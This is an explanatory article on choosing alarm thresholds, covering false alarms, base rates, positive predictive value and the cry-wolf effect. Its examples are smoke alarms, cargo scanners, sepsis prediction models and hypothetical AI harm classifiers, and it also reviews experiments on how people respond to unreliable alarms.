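# Setting alarm thresholds: false alarms, the cry-wolf effect and AI harm classifiers

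## What an alarm threshold decides

An alarm threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alarm. Smoke alarms, cargo scanners and medical tests have thresholds, and so do harm classifiers, the automated systems AI companies use to screen their models' inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Each of these detectors measures something that tends to be higher when the hazard is present, rather than observing the hazard directly. Somebody has to choose how high the measurement must be to sound an alarm or stop a request. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described in general terms how a threshold converts evidence that comes in degrees into a yes-or-no decision.

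The household smoke alarm is a familiar example. American fire engineers measure smoke by the percentage of light it blocks over one foot of air, and UL 217, the US manufacturing standard for smoke alarms, sets limits in those units. Cleary (2016), in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, lists the limits introduced in the standard's 2015 edition. When polyurethane foam, common in modern sofas, burns with a flame, the alarm must sound by the time the smoke blocks 5 percent of the light per foot, or 12 percent if the foam only smolders. When someone broils hamburgers in the test room, the alarm must stay silent at least until the smoke blocks more than 1.5 percent.

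Manufacturers have to fit a threshold between those limits, which is difficult because cooking smoke can be similar to smoke from a fire that has just started. "Cooking is almost a fire," says Amy Mensch, a fire researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*.

At any threshold, every episode ends in one of four ways. If there is a fire, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If burnt toast sets off the alarm, that is a false alarm, even though the smoke was real and the sensor worked as designed. Fire engineers usually call this a "nuisance alarm". If the toast browns and the alarm stays silent, that is a correct silence, which goes unnoticed.

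Misses and false alarms both do harm. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, works through the four outcomes for a British radar operator in the Second World War, who had to judge whether the dots on a screen were enemy aircraft or weather. A miss could let the enemy catch the defending planes on the ground. A false alarm sent pilots up for nothing, which burned scarce fuel and left them more tired when the next real raid came.

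### Four counts and the rates they give

Most of the confusion about false alarms comes from dividing the right count by the wrong total. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), written for US defense and homeland security managers who had run into this problem, illustrates it with a made-up example. A scanner checks 10,100 items bound for the hold of an airplane, 100 of which contain explosives. Staff open every item that sets off the alarm and load the rest unopened.

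| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 500 false alarms | 590 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 9,500 correct silences | 9,510 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The **hit rate** is the share of real hazards that trigger the alarm: 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless cases that trigger it: 500 out of 10,000, or 5 percent.
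- The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which the hazard is really present: 100 out of 10,100, or about 1 percent.
- The **positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of alarms that are real: 90 out of 590, or about 15 percent.

The scanner has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, yet 85 percent of its alarms are false. Both figures count the same 500 false alarms. The 5 percent is their share of all harmless items, and the 85 percent is their share of all alarms. A manager who hears "5 percent false alarms" may conclude that 19 alarms in 20 are real, when fewer than one in six are.

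Cazares attributes much of the friction between the people who build detectors and the people who use them to this gap. Developers test a scanner on known threats and known clutter, so they see its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and they are pleased. The people opening boxes see only the alarms, so their experience reflects the PPV. Unlike the other two rates, the PPV depends on how common the hazard is, and when the hazard is rare it can be very low even for a detector that did well in testing.

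Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Cazares reserves "false alarm rate" for the number of false alarms per hour, per square mile or per meter of road, and calls the 5 percent figure the "probability of false alarm". She adds that defense documents sometimes use these terms and the PPV interchangeably. "Sensitivity" also has several meanings. In medicine it means the hit rate. To a fire engineer, a more sensitive smoke alarm has a lower threshold, so it sounds at thinner smoke. In an interactive figure from Hanover College, it means a third property, how well a detector tells hazards from harmless cases.

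Correct silences are easy to count in the cargo example because boxes come one at a time. A smoke alarm runs all day, so it is unclear whether to count one correct silence per minute, per day or per meal. Cazares raises the same difficulty for a vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs. The number of places where it correctly found nothing, and therefore the false-alarm rate, depends on whether one divides the road into ten-meter or one-centimeter pieces. Somebody has to define a case before calculating the rate. In *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) treated each run of cooking as one case. They recorded which alarms sounded in each of 120 runs, which covered ten menus from toast to stir-fried vegetables. The range hood was on in half the runs.

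A smoke alarm's false-alarm rate measured over 120 runs of cooking is specific to that mix of menus, and a household that often fries bacon should expect a different rate. When a developer quotes a false-alarm rate, it is worth asking which harmless cases were used to measure it.

### Two curves and a line

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of this. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and psychologists took it up to study how people perceive faint sights and sounds. Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, opens with the example of a foggy street, where you hear what may be footsteps and see what may be an outline. The theory assumes that you combine these clues into one number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next because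 fog, people and nerve responses vary.

When plotted, the scores a detector gives to harmless cases form a hump, and the scores it gives to real hazards form another hump further to the right. In the standard version of signal detection theory, both humps are bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations, is the separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". When d′ is zero, the humps coincide and the detector is useless, and when d′ is very large, they barely overlap.

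The threshold is a vertical line drawn through this picture, and everything to the right of it sets off the alarm. The share of the hazard hump to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the share of the harmless hump to the right is the false-alarm rate. The rest of the hazard hump is the miss rate.

Because the shapes are known, one can work backwards from the two rates to the separation. Convert each rate to a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the center of a bell curve that corresponds to that share of its area) and subtract:

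d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In Landy's example, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 occasions with a signal and 21 false alarms on 60 without one. Those rates, 78.3 and 35 percent, have z-scores of 0.784 and −0.385, so the separation is about 1.17. The cargo scanner's hit rate of 90 percent and false alarm rate of 5 percent have z-scores of 1.28 and −1.64, so its separation is much larger, about 2.9. Its threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average harmless score.

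The table below shows the effect of changing only the threshold. The middle row is the original scanner, and the other two rows are calculated from the bell-curve model with the same separation and the same 10,100 items.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average harmless score) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97 | 3 | 1,587 | 6% |
| 1.64 | 90 | 10 | 500 | 15% |
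| 2.33 | 73 | 27 | 100 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold finds seven more bombs but requires more than a thousand extra searches. Raising it saves 400 searches but lets 17 more bombs onto planes. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Where to set it depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

The only way to reduce both errors at once is to move the humps apart, which changing the threshold can't do. A better scanner with a separation of 4, using the threshold in the bottom row, would find 95 bombs with 100 false alarms, which beats the original scanner on both counts. That improvement requires a better sensor, more information per item or a better way of combining what the sensor measures.

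The smoke alarm standard illustrates the difference. According to NIST, the panel of experts behind the new tests wanted every alarm to respond well both to smoldering fires, which photoelectric (light-based) sensors detect better, and to flaming fires, which ionization sensors detect better. The panel worried that manufacturers would achieve this simply by making alarms too easy to set off, so it added the hamburger test. Since June 30, 2024, new alarms have had to pass all of these tests. Manufacturers can still change the threshold, but the hamburger test limits how sensitive they can make an alarm, and one that fails both the fire tests and the hamburger test needs more separation. Putting both kinds of sensor in one alarm and sounding it whenever either one trips may not increase separation, because cooking can then set off the alarm through either sensor. Cleary doubted that manufacturers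 could pass with such a simple approach.

A single graph, the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"), can show every threshold a detector could use. It has the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical, with a point for each threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing sets off the alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. In between it bows toward the top left corner, and the greater the separation, the deeper the bow. For a separation of about 1, WISE, a set of online statistics tutorials, gives three points on the curve: a hit rate of 85 percent with a false-alarm rate of 52 percent, 77 with 40, and 30 with 6.5. The cargo scanner has a false-alarm rate close to the last of these, 5 percent, but a hit rate of 90 percent.

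People often summarize the curve by the area beneath it. Landy proves that, under the standard model, this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it runs from one half for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. The area is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over every threshold, including many that no one would use. A cargo scanner that has to keep false alarms below 1 percent operates only in a thin strip at the left edge of the graph, where two detectors with the same area can differ a lot.

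The bell curves are an assumption as well. Landy shows that when one hump is wider than the other, the ROC curve becomes lopsided. If a few harmless boxes look almost exactly like bombs, the harmless hump has a longer tail than a bell curve, and raising the threshold will remove fewer false alarms than the table above predicts. Anyone with a good set of cases whose true nature is known can plot the ROC curve without assuming a shape for the humps, by running the detector on those cases and recording the hit and false-alarm rates at each threshold.

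### Who acts on the alarm

So far an alarm has counted as a success whenever it sounds for a real hazard, but somebody usually has to act on it. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways people depend on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, as the cargo staff do when they open a flagged box. Reliance is carrying on without checking when the alarm is silent, as they do when they load the unflagged boxes.

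Reliance looks very safe in the cargo example, largely because the base rate of bombs is low. Before any scanning, 99 percent of the boxes are harmless, and this rises to 99.9 percent among the boxes that don't set off the alarm. The scanner still misses ten bombs, which go into the hold.

The cry-wolf effect is the fall in compliance that follows experience of false alarms. Breznitz (1984) named it in *Cry Wolf*, after the fable of the shepherd boy, although the book's chapter titles call it "the false alarm effect". If the effect is strong, a low threshold can stop fewer hazards than a high one. Suppose that, after many false alarms, the cargo staff properly search only half of the items that set off the alarm. The scanner still has a hit rate of 90 percent, but the airline now stops only 45 bombs in 100, fewer than it would with the high threshold in the bottom row and staff who searched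 everything. When a person must answer the alarm, the share of hazards stopped is roughly the hit rate multiplied by compliance, and the threshold may affect both.

Some safeguards work without anyone having to respond. The cooktop that Mensch and colleagues used for their kitchen tests had a temperature sensor in each burner that switches the burner off and on to keep it from getting hot enough to ignite oil. No one has to hear or believe an alarm, and earlier false alarms don't change how the sensor responds to a real hazard, so the cry-wolf effect in its ordinary form cannot arise.

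False alarms have different effects when a device acts on them automatically. A cook whose toast sets off a smoke alarm can clear the smoke, and the toast is unharmed. But if a burner cuts out under a harmless pan, dinner stops cooking before anyone has checked whether the cut-out was warranted. Mensch and colleagues had this problem when the burner switched off before some dishes were well done, so they used a separate burner without the sensor. That was reasonable for researchers, and an annoyed user of any automatic safeguard might do the same by finding a way around it or a product without it.

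The PPV matters to someone who answers alarms all day, because it determines how often the effort is worthwhile, while the false-alarm rate matters to someone whose harmless activity an automatic safeguard may interrupt, because it is the chance of interruption each time. A harm classifier that blocks requests on its own works like the burner. If it passes its alarms to a human reviewer instead, the reviewer is in the position of the cargo staff and has to decide whether the next alarm deserves as close a look as the first.

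## How rare the hazard is, and what share of alarms will be real

The cargo scanner's PPV of 15 percent came from counting alarms after the event. Someone planning an alarm can instead predict its PPV from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, using Bayes' rule. This theorem lets us use the probability that the alarm sounds when there is a bomb to work out the probability that there is a bomb when the alarm sounds.

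### From three rates to the PPV

Start with any number of cases, N. The hazards among them number N × base rate, and the detector catches a share of these equal to its hit rate:

real alarms = N × base rate × hit rate

The other N × (1 − base rate) cases are harmless, and the detector flags a share of these equal to its false-alarm rate:

false alarms = N × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

The PPV is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

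PPV = hit rate × base rate ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

For the scanner this gives 0.0089 ÷ (0.0089 + 0.0495), or 15 percent, which matches the count.

The rule is easier to apply mentally with odds. Before the scan, the odds that a box holds a bomb are 100 to 10,000, or 1 to 100. An alarm multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 100, or 18 chances in 118, so a box that sets off the alarm still probably doesn't hold a bomb.

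A hypothetical AI company faces a much rarer hazard. It runs a harm classifier over 10 million exchanges a day between users and its model, and 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier has the same 90 percent hit rate as the scanner and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, one-fiftieth of the scanner's. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so the PPV is 90 ÷ 10,090, or about 0.9 percent.

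Each flag is strong evidence of harm because it multiplies the odds by 900, but those odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a reviewer who opened every flag would find only about one harmful exchange in 112. With the same error rates, a classifier that blocks requests on its own would stop nine in ten harmful exchanges and interrupt only one harmless exchange in a thousand, which most users would hardly notice.

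### The false-alarm rate that a wanted PPV requires

One can also run the formula backwards, choosing a PPV and solving for the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = hit rate × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

If the company wants half of its flags to be real, the last fraction, (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, equals 1, so the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.9 × 0.00001, or 9 in a million. That is less than a hundredth of the company's original 0.1 percent. A PPV of 10 percent would require a rate of 81 in a million, and a PPV of 90 percent would require 1 in a million. As a rule of thumb, for half the alarms for a rare hazard to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate.

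| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 in a million | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 in a million | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 100 in a million | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 9 in a million | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100% | 9 in a million | 100 | 90 | 53% |

Increasing the hit rate from 90 to 100 percent barely raises the PPV, the share of flags that are real, because it adds only a ninth more true flags. The false-alarm rate has far more room to improve, since it can fall a hundredfold. Catching the ten extra harmful exchanges may still be well worth it.

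The table keeps the hit rate at 90 percent while the false-alarm rate falls, which requires a better classifier. Raising the threshold on the same classifier would lower the hit rate too. If the scores follow the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, the example classifier's curves are about 4.4 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold until half the flags were real would then reduce the harmful exchanges it catches each day from 90 to about 48. That estimate depends on the far tail of the harmless scores, where a bell curve is least likely to fit.

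### Car crashes and computer break-ins

By 1997, radar had become cheap and reliable enough for engineers to build sensitive collision-warning systems for drivers with low false-alarm rates. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed analytically that only a small proportion of these systems' alarms could still be real, because collisions are so rare. Experience with other technologies had already shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

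*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument with numbers for software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

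He then imagines a small office network with a couple of dozen users, which produces a million log entries a day. He assumes two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten entries. That makes 20 suspicious entries in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Only one security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

If the software catches every break-in and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of break-ins at the same false-alarm rate, the PPV drops to 58 percent. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the PPV falls to about 2 percent, even if the software catches every break-in. The officer then gets about 100 false alarms a day (counting each batch of ten log entries as one event) and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability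 to recognize an attack, limits how useful such software can be.

He compared this requirement with the test results then available. Systems that flagged unusual behavior had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks.

His argument is weakest on the base rate, which he assumed rather than measured and called subjective. With 20 break-ins a day instead of two, the PPV at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 17 percent instead of 2. He thought his assumed rate was more likely to prove too high in future, because faster computers would write more log entries without attracting proportionally more attacks.

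### Why a detector that does well in testing disappoints in use

Testers need harmful examples to measure a hit rate. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, they would have to label 10 million ordinary exchanges to find 100 harmful ones. So they usually collect or write harmful examples and mix them with harmless ones, often in similar numbers.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical classifier tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges. It flags 900 of the harmful ones and, on average, one of the harmless ones, so 99.9 percent of its flags are real. If the test cases resemble real ones, its hit rate and false-alarm rate will be the same in use, but only 0.9 percent of its flags will be real because the base rate falls from 50 percent to 0.001 percent. The developer therefore needs to recalculate the test's PPV with the real base rate to predict what share of flags will be real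 in use.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a detector gets right, is also misleading, because a classifier that never flagged anything would get 99.999 percent of the company's exchanges right.

A small test set also can't show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless examples, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence limit. That rate would produce 30,000 false flags a day on 10 million daily exchanges. Testers would need more than a million harmless examples to see even ten false alarms at the rate of 9 in a million.

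The harmless examples in a test may also be too easy. Axelsson raised this concern about a US military evaluation of intrusion detectors, which used simulated network traffic. When the testers introduced attacks that were new to the detectors, hit rates fell sharply, but false-alarm rates did not rise. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks and left the ordinary traffic much the same. Real networks keep producing new kinds of harmless activity, which a detector with a narrow definition of normal would flag.

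The resulting low PPV can lead operators to respond to alarms slowly or not at all, as Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) note in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

### A sepsis alarm in real hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and outside researchers have since compared its scores with what happened to patients.

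Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of them. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Epic's documentation had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the usual threshold, the model flagged 33 percent of the stays with sepsis (the hit rate), and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (the PPV).

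Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 17 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, the same model would have had a PPV of about 66 percent. A model as good as the cargo scanner would have had a PPV of about 56 percent on the Michigan patients. The sepsis model's low PPV therefore came both from the 7 percent base rate and from its weakness at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

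Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, quotes one of the researchers saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Changing the definition of a hazard changes its base rate, and can also change the hit rate and false-alarm rate.

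Later studies of the first version gave mixed results. The introduction to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, and the alarm went off in 7,183 of them. The PPV was 7.6 percent if an alarm counted as real only when sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4 percent if it counted whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the visit. In half of the visits counted as successes under the second definition, though, the alarm came after the sepsis had begun.

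Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alarm that went off at random. Its false-alarm rate was 4.5 percent, about the same as the real alarm's, and it was right 98 percent of the time when it stayed silent. When a hazard is rare, almost any alarm that rarely goes off will have figures like these, so they are weak evidence that it works.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. They set the threshold at each site to give a hit rate of 60 percent. At that hit rate the old version's PPV ranged from 7 to 14 percent, and the new version did better everywhere:

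| Health system | Area under ROC curve | Base rate | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

(The base rates leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably.)

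MetroHealth, in Cleveland, was where the model best distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, and the false-alarm rate there was a third of Oregon's. But sepsis was also much rarer than in Oregon, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alarms were real. With Oregon's base rate, about half would have been real. The threshold that gave a 60 percent hit rate also differed between hospitals, with a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

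These PPVs treat a whole hospital stay as one case. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and if each score counts as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next four hours, the PPV is 2 to 4 percent. Repeated scores for one patient create more chances of a false alarm, and sepsis is much rarer in any given four hours than over a whole stay. Wong and colleagues suggested silencing repeat alarms for eight hours, which would reduce the number of alarms but, as they note, would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

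### When the base rate is unknown

Hospitals can look up how many past patients had sepsis. For other hazards, there is often no such record, or it covers only the hazards somebody noticed. Cazares advises managers of threat detectors to make a rough estimate from historical data or intelligence tips, and to expect it to vary with time and place. It's better to make the estimate early, while there is still time to change how people will use the detector.

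A rough estimate is enough if one calculates the PPV over the whole plausible range. For the hypothetical classifier, with its hit rate of 90 percent and false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the results are:

| Base rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

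Even if the company doesn't know which of the last three rows applies, it can plan for 10,000 to 11,000 flags a day, because more than nine in ten will be false in all three. Anyone who proposes having people read every flag needs to justify that work given these numbers, or add a second check that removes most of the false flags first.

The number of flags is a poor guide to the base rate, though. Going from 1 harmful exchange in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds only 81 flags a day to about 10,000, and a slight change in what harmless users talk about could do the same. To learn the base rate, someone has to read a random sample of the flags and see how many are real. Then:

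base rate = PPV × share of all cases flagged ÷ hit rate

If 9 of 1,000 sampled flags turn out to be harmful, the PPV is about 0.9 percent. The classifier flags about 0.1 percent of all exchanges, so about 9 in a million exchanges are both flagged and harmful. Dividing by the hit rate of 0.9 gives a base rate of 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. Nine is a small number, and another sample could easily contain five or fourteen. The hit rate is a bigger worry, because it was measured on harmful examples that testers already had. If the classifier catches only 45 percent of harmful exchanges in actual use, the base rate is twice the estimate.

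### Groups with different base rates

A single base rate can also hide large differences between groups. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system. The base rate was 2.9 percent under the definition of sepsis that the hospitals had used to train the model. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, the hit rate was 82.4 percent, the false-alarm rate 19.3 percent and the PPV 11.4 percent.

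Among emergency patients whom nurses had rated most urgent on arrival, 18 percent had sepsis, compared with 5 percent in the next group, 1.8 percent in the third and 0.1 percent among the remaining, less urgent patients. If the overall hit rate and false-alarm rate held in every group, about 49, 18, 7 and 0.5 percent of alarms would be real, respectively. An alarm would deserve immediate attention in the most urgent group but would almost always be false in the last.

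That calculation is too optimistic about the most urgent patients, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate also vary between groups. Dutta and colleagues found that the area under the curve fell from 0.95 among the less urgent patients to 0.74 among the most urgent, presumably because very sick people look alike whether or not they have sepsis. So it's necessary to measure all three rates in each group, using groups that staff can identify when the alarm sounds. Sepsis was also far more common among patients the hospital later admitted than among those it sent home, but staff can't use that difference if the alarm sounds before the decision to admit.

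The hypothetical AI company could do the same. Suppose that 91 of its 100 daily harmful exchanges come from one million exchanges on a particular subject, and the other 9 from the remaining nine million. With the same classifier and threshold, the PPV is about 7.6 percent in the smaller group and 0.09 percent in the larger. The smaller group produces about a tenth of all flags but about nine-tenths of the correct ones, so it makes sense for reviewers to start there. The company would have to keep checking the split, because people who want harmful help have a reason to disguise their requests as part of the larger group.

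## How people respond to unreliable alarms in experiments

Axelsson's security officer had to decide at each alarm whether to stop working and look. In most laboratory experiments on that decision, participants do a task that takes up their attention, such as steering a dot or doing sums, while an alarm interrupts them. The experimenters decide how many of the alarms are real, so they can vary the PPV and count the responses, which is hard to do in a working hospital.

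### Answering some alarms and not others

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tested 138 students at the University of Central Florida. They worked on two computer tasks in turn while alarms of low, medium or high urgency went off. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were real. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy. Alarm urgency and the difficulty of the main task modestly affected how often students responded.

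Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published a journal article on probability matching in 1995. According to Manzey and colleagues, it used the same three PPVs as the 1993 dissertation and found the same split between a large majority who matched and about 10 percent who responded to all alarms or none. Gilson supervised the dissertation, so the two may well describe the same students, and it's safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

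Getty, Swets, Pickett and Gonthier (1995) studied how fast people responded to alarms. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when the PPV was 39 percent or higher and slow when it was 25 percent, the lowest PPV tested. That looks more like a step than the gradual decline in Bliss's data. People may keep responding promptly until the PPV falls below some level, and then put off dealing with the alarm.

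Matching feels sensible, but it is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a real alarm from a false one. Suppose a share p of the alarms is real and someone answers a share q of them, picked without knowing which are which. That person is right about the real alarms they answer and the false ones they ignore:

share correct = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + q × (2p − 1)

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is always at one end. If more than half the alarms are real, it's best to answer all of them, and if fewer than half are real, to ignore all of them. Someone who matches sets q equal to p and does worse:

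| PPV | Always choosing the better response | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| 75% (or 25%) | 75% correct | 62.5% correct |
| 90% (or 10%) | 90% correct | 82% correct |

The loss is greatest at PPVs of 25 and 75 percent, which happen to be two of the three that Bliss used.

Counting correct responses treats a missed hazard and a wasted response as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a miss is much worse, answering every alarm can be the best policy even at a PPV of 10 percent. But the payoff is still a straight line in q, so there's no reason to answer some alarms and not others. Someone who matches their response rate to a PPV of 25 percent ignores three-quarters of the real hazards and answers a quarter of the false alarms.

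Manzey and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to do nothing while an alarm is sounding, and that they answer some alarms as a compromise between taking them seriously and getting on with other work. Another possible reason is that alarms outside the laboratory usually come with clues about whether they are false. For example, a cook who has just put bread in the toaster knows a likely cause of the smoke alarm, which its PPV doesn't take into account. Answering selectively is sensible when there are such clues, and people may keep doing it in experiments that remove them.

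### Averages that hide different strategies

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 256 students played operators in a simulated chemical plant. On one part of the screen, they worked out how much of each chemical to order and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. On another, containers of finished product arrived about six times a minute. A light turned green or red to show the result of an automatic quality check, and the participant could let the container pass or click a button to have it reworked. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. Participants' points affected how much money they received.

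The alarm had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent throughout, a separation of 1.09. The experimenters varied the PPV by changing only the share of bad containers, from 5 to 81 percent. This gave PPVs of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, with a different group of participants for each. Everyone practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the exact numbers of hits, misses and false alarms to expect.

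The 56 participants in the first experiment had no way to check whether a red light was right. By the second half of the session, the group with a PPV of 10 percent answered about 16 percent of the alarms, while the groups with PPVs of 70 and 90 percent answered nearly all of them. At PPVs of 50 percent or less, the averages look like probability matching. The individual participants were doing something else:

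| PPV | Participants | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Most participants, 35 of the 56, answered either all of the alarms or none. Those who answered only some usually answered more than matching would predict. They answered 20 percent of alarms at a PPV of 10 percent, and 66 percent at a PPV of 50 percent. Bliss had found far fewer people who answered all or none. The Berlin participants had practiced with feedback and knew the PPV exactly, which may have made the better strategy easier to see.

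How compliance varies between operators matters when planning a team. An average of 16 percent could mean that every operator answers about one alarm in six, so all are about equally unreliable. It could also mean that a few operators answer often and the rest never do, in which case whether anyone deals with a hazard depends on who is on shift.

Ignoring alarms also had a benefit, since participants with PPVs of 50 percent or less spent less time on the alarms and so placed more correct orders than the others. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey looked at what seem to be the same 56 people and asked whether those who ignored alarms had stopped trusting the alarm. After practice, participants estimated the PPV fairly well, although they guessed too high at 10 percent and too low at 70 and 90 percent. Their estimates predicted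 how often they answered alarms, and adding their trust ratings did not improve the prediction. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 50 percent, where the alarm was least informative, although people answered more alarms there than at 10 percent. At least in this setting, the cry-wolf effect seems to come from people's judgments about how to spend their time, and it may not involve any particular distrust.

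### Letting people check the alarm

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check a container before deciding. They opened a menu, chose the container and waited two seconds for an image that always showed its true state. The whole check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't place orders. Manzey and colleagues call the result of the check "alarm validity information".

Participants checked most alarms at every PPV from 10 to 70 percent. The researchers had expected them to check most often at 50 percent, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and to ignore most alarms at 10 percent, where nine in ten are false. The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared, as nobody at the two lowest PPVs ignored 90 percent of alarms and only two people there ignored more than half.

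People made better decisions about alarms when a smaller share of them were real. They judged 98 percent of alarms correctly at a PPV of 10 percent but only 82 percent at a PPV of 70 percent, because at the higher PPV they often clicked "rework" without looking.

Participants accepted a 10 percent chance of reworking a good container but not a 10 percent chance of letting a bad one through, even though both errors carried the same point penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that playing the operator of a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse than its penalty, or that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly following an alarm than for wrongly ignoring one.

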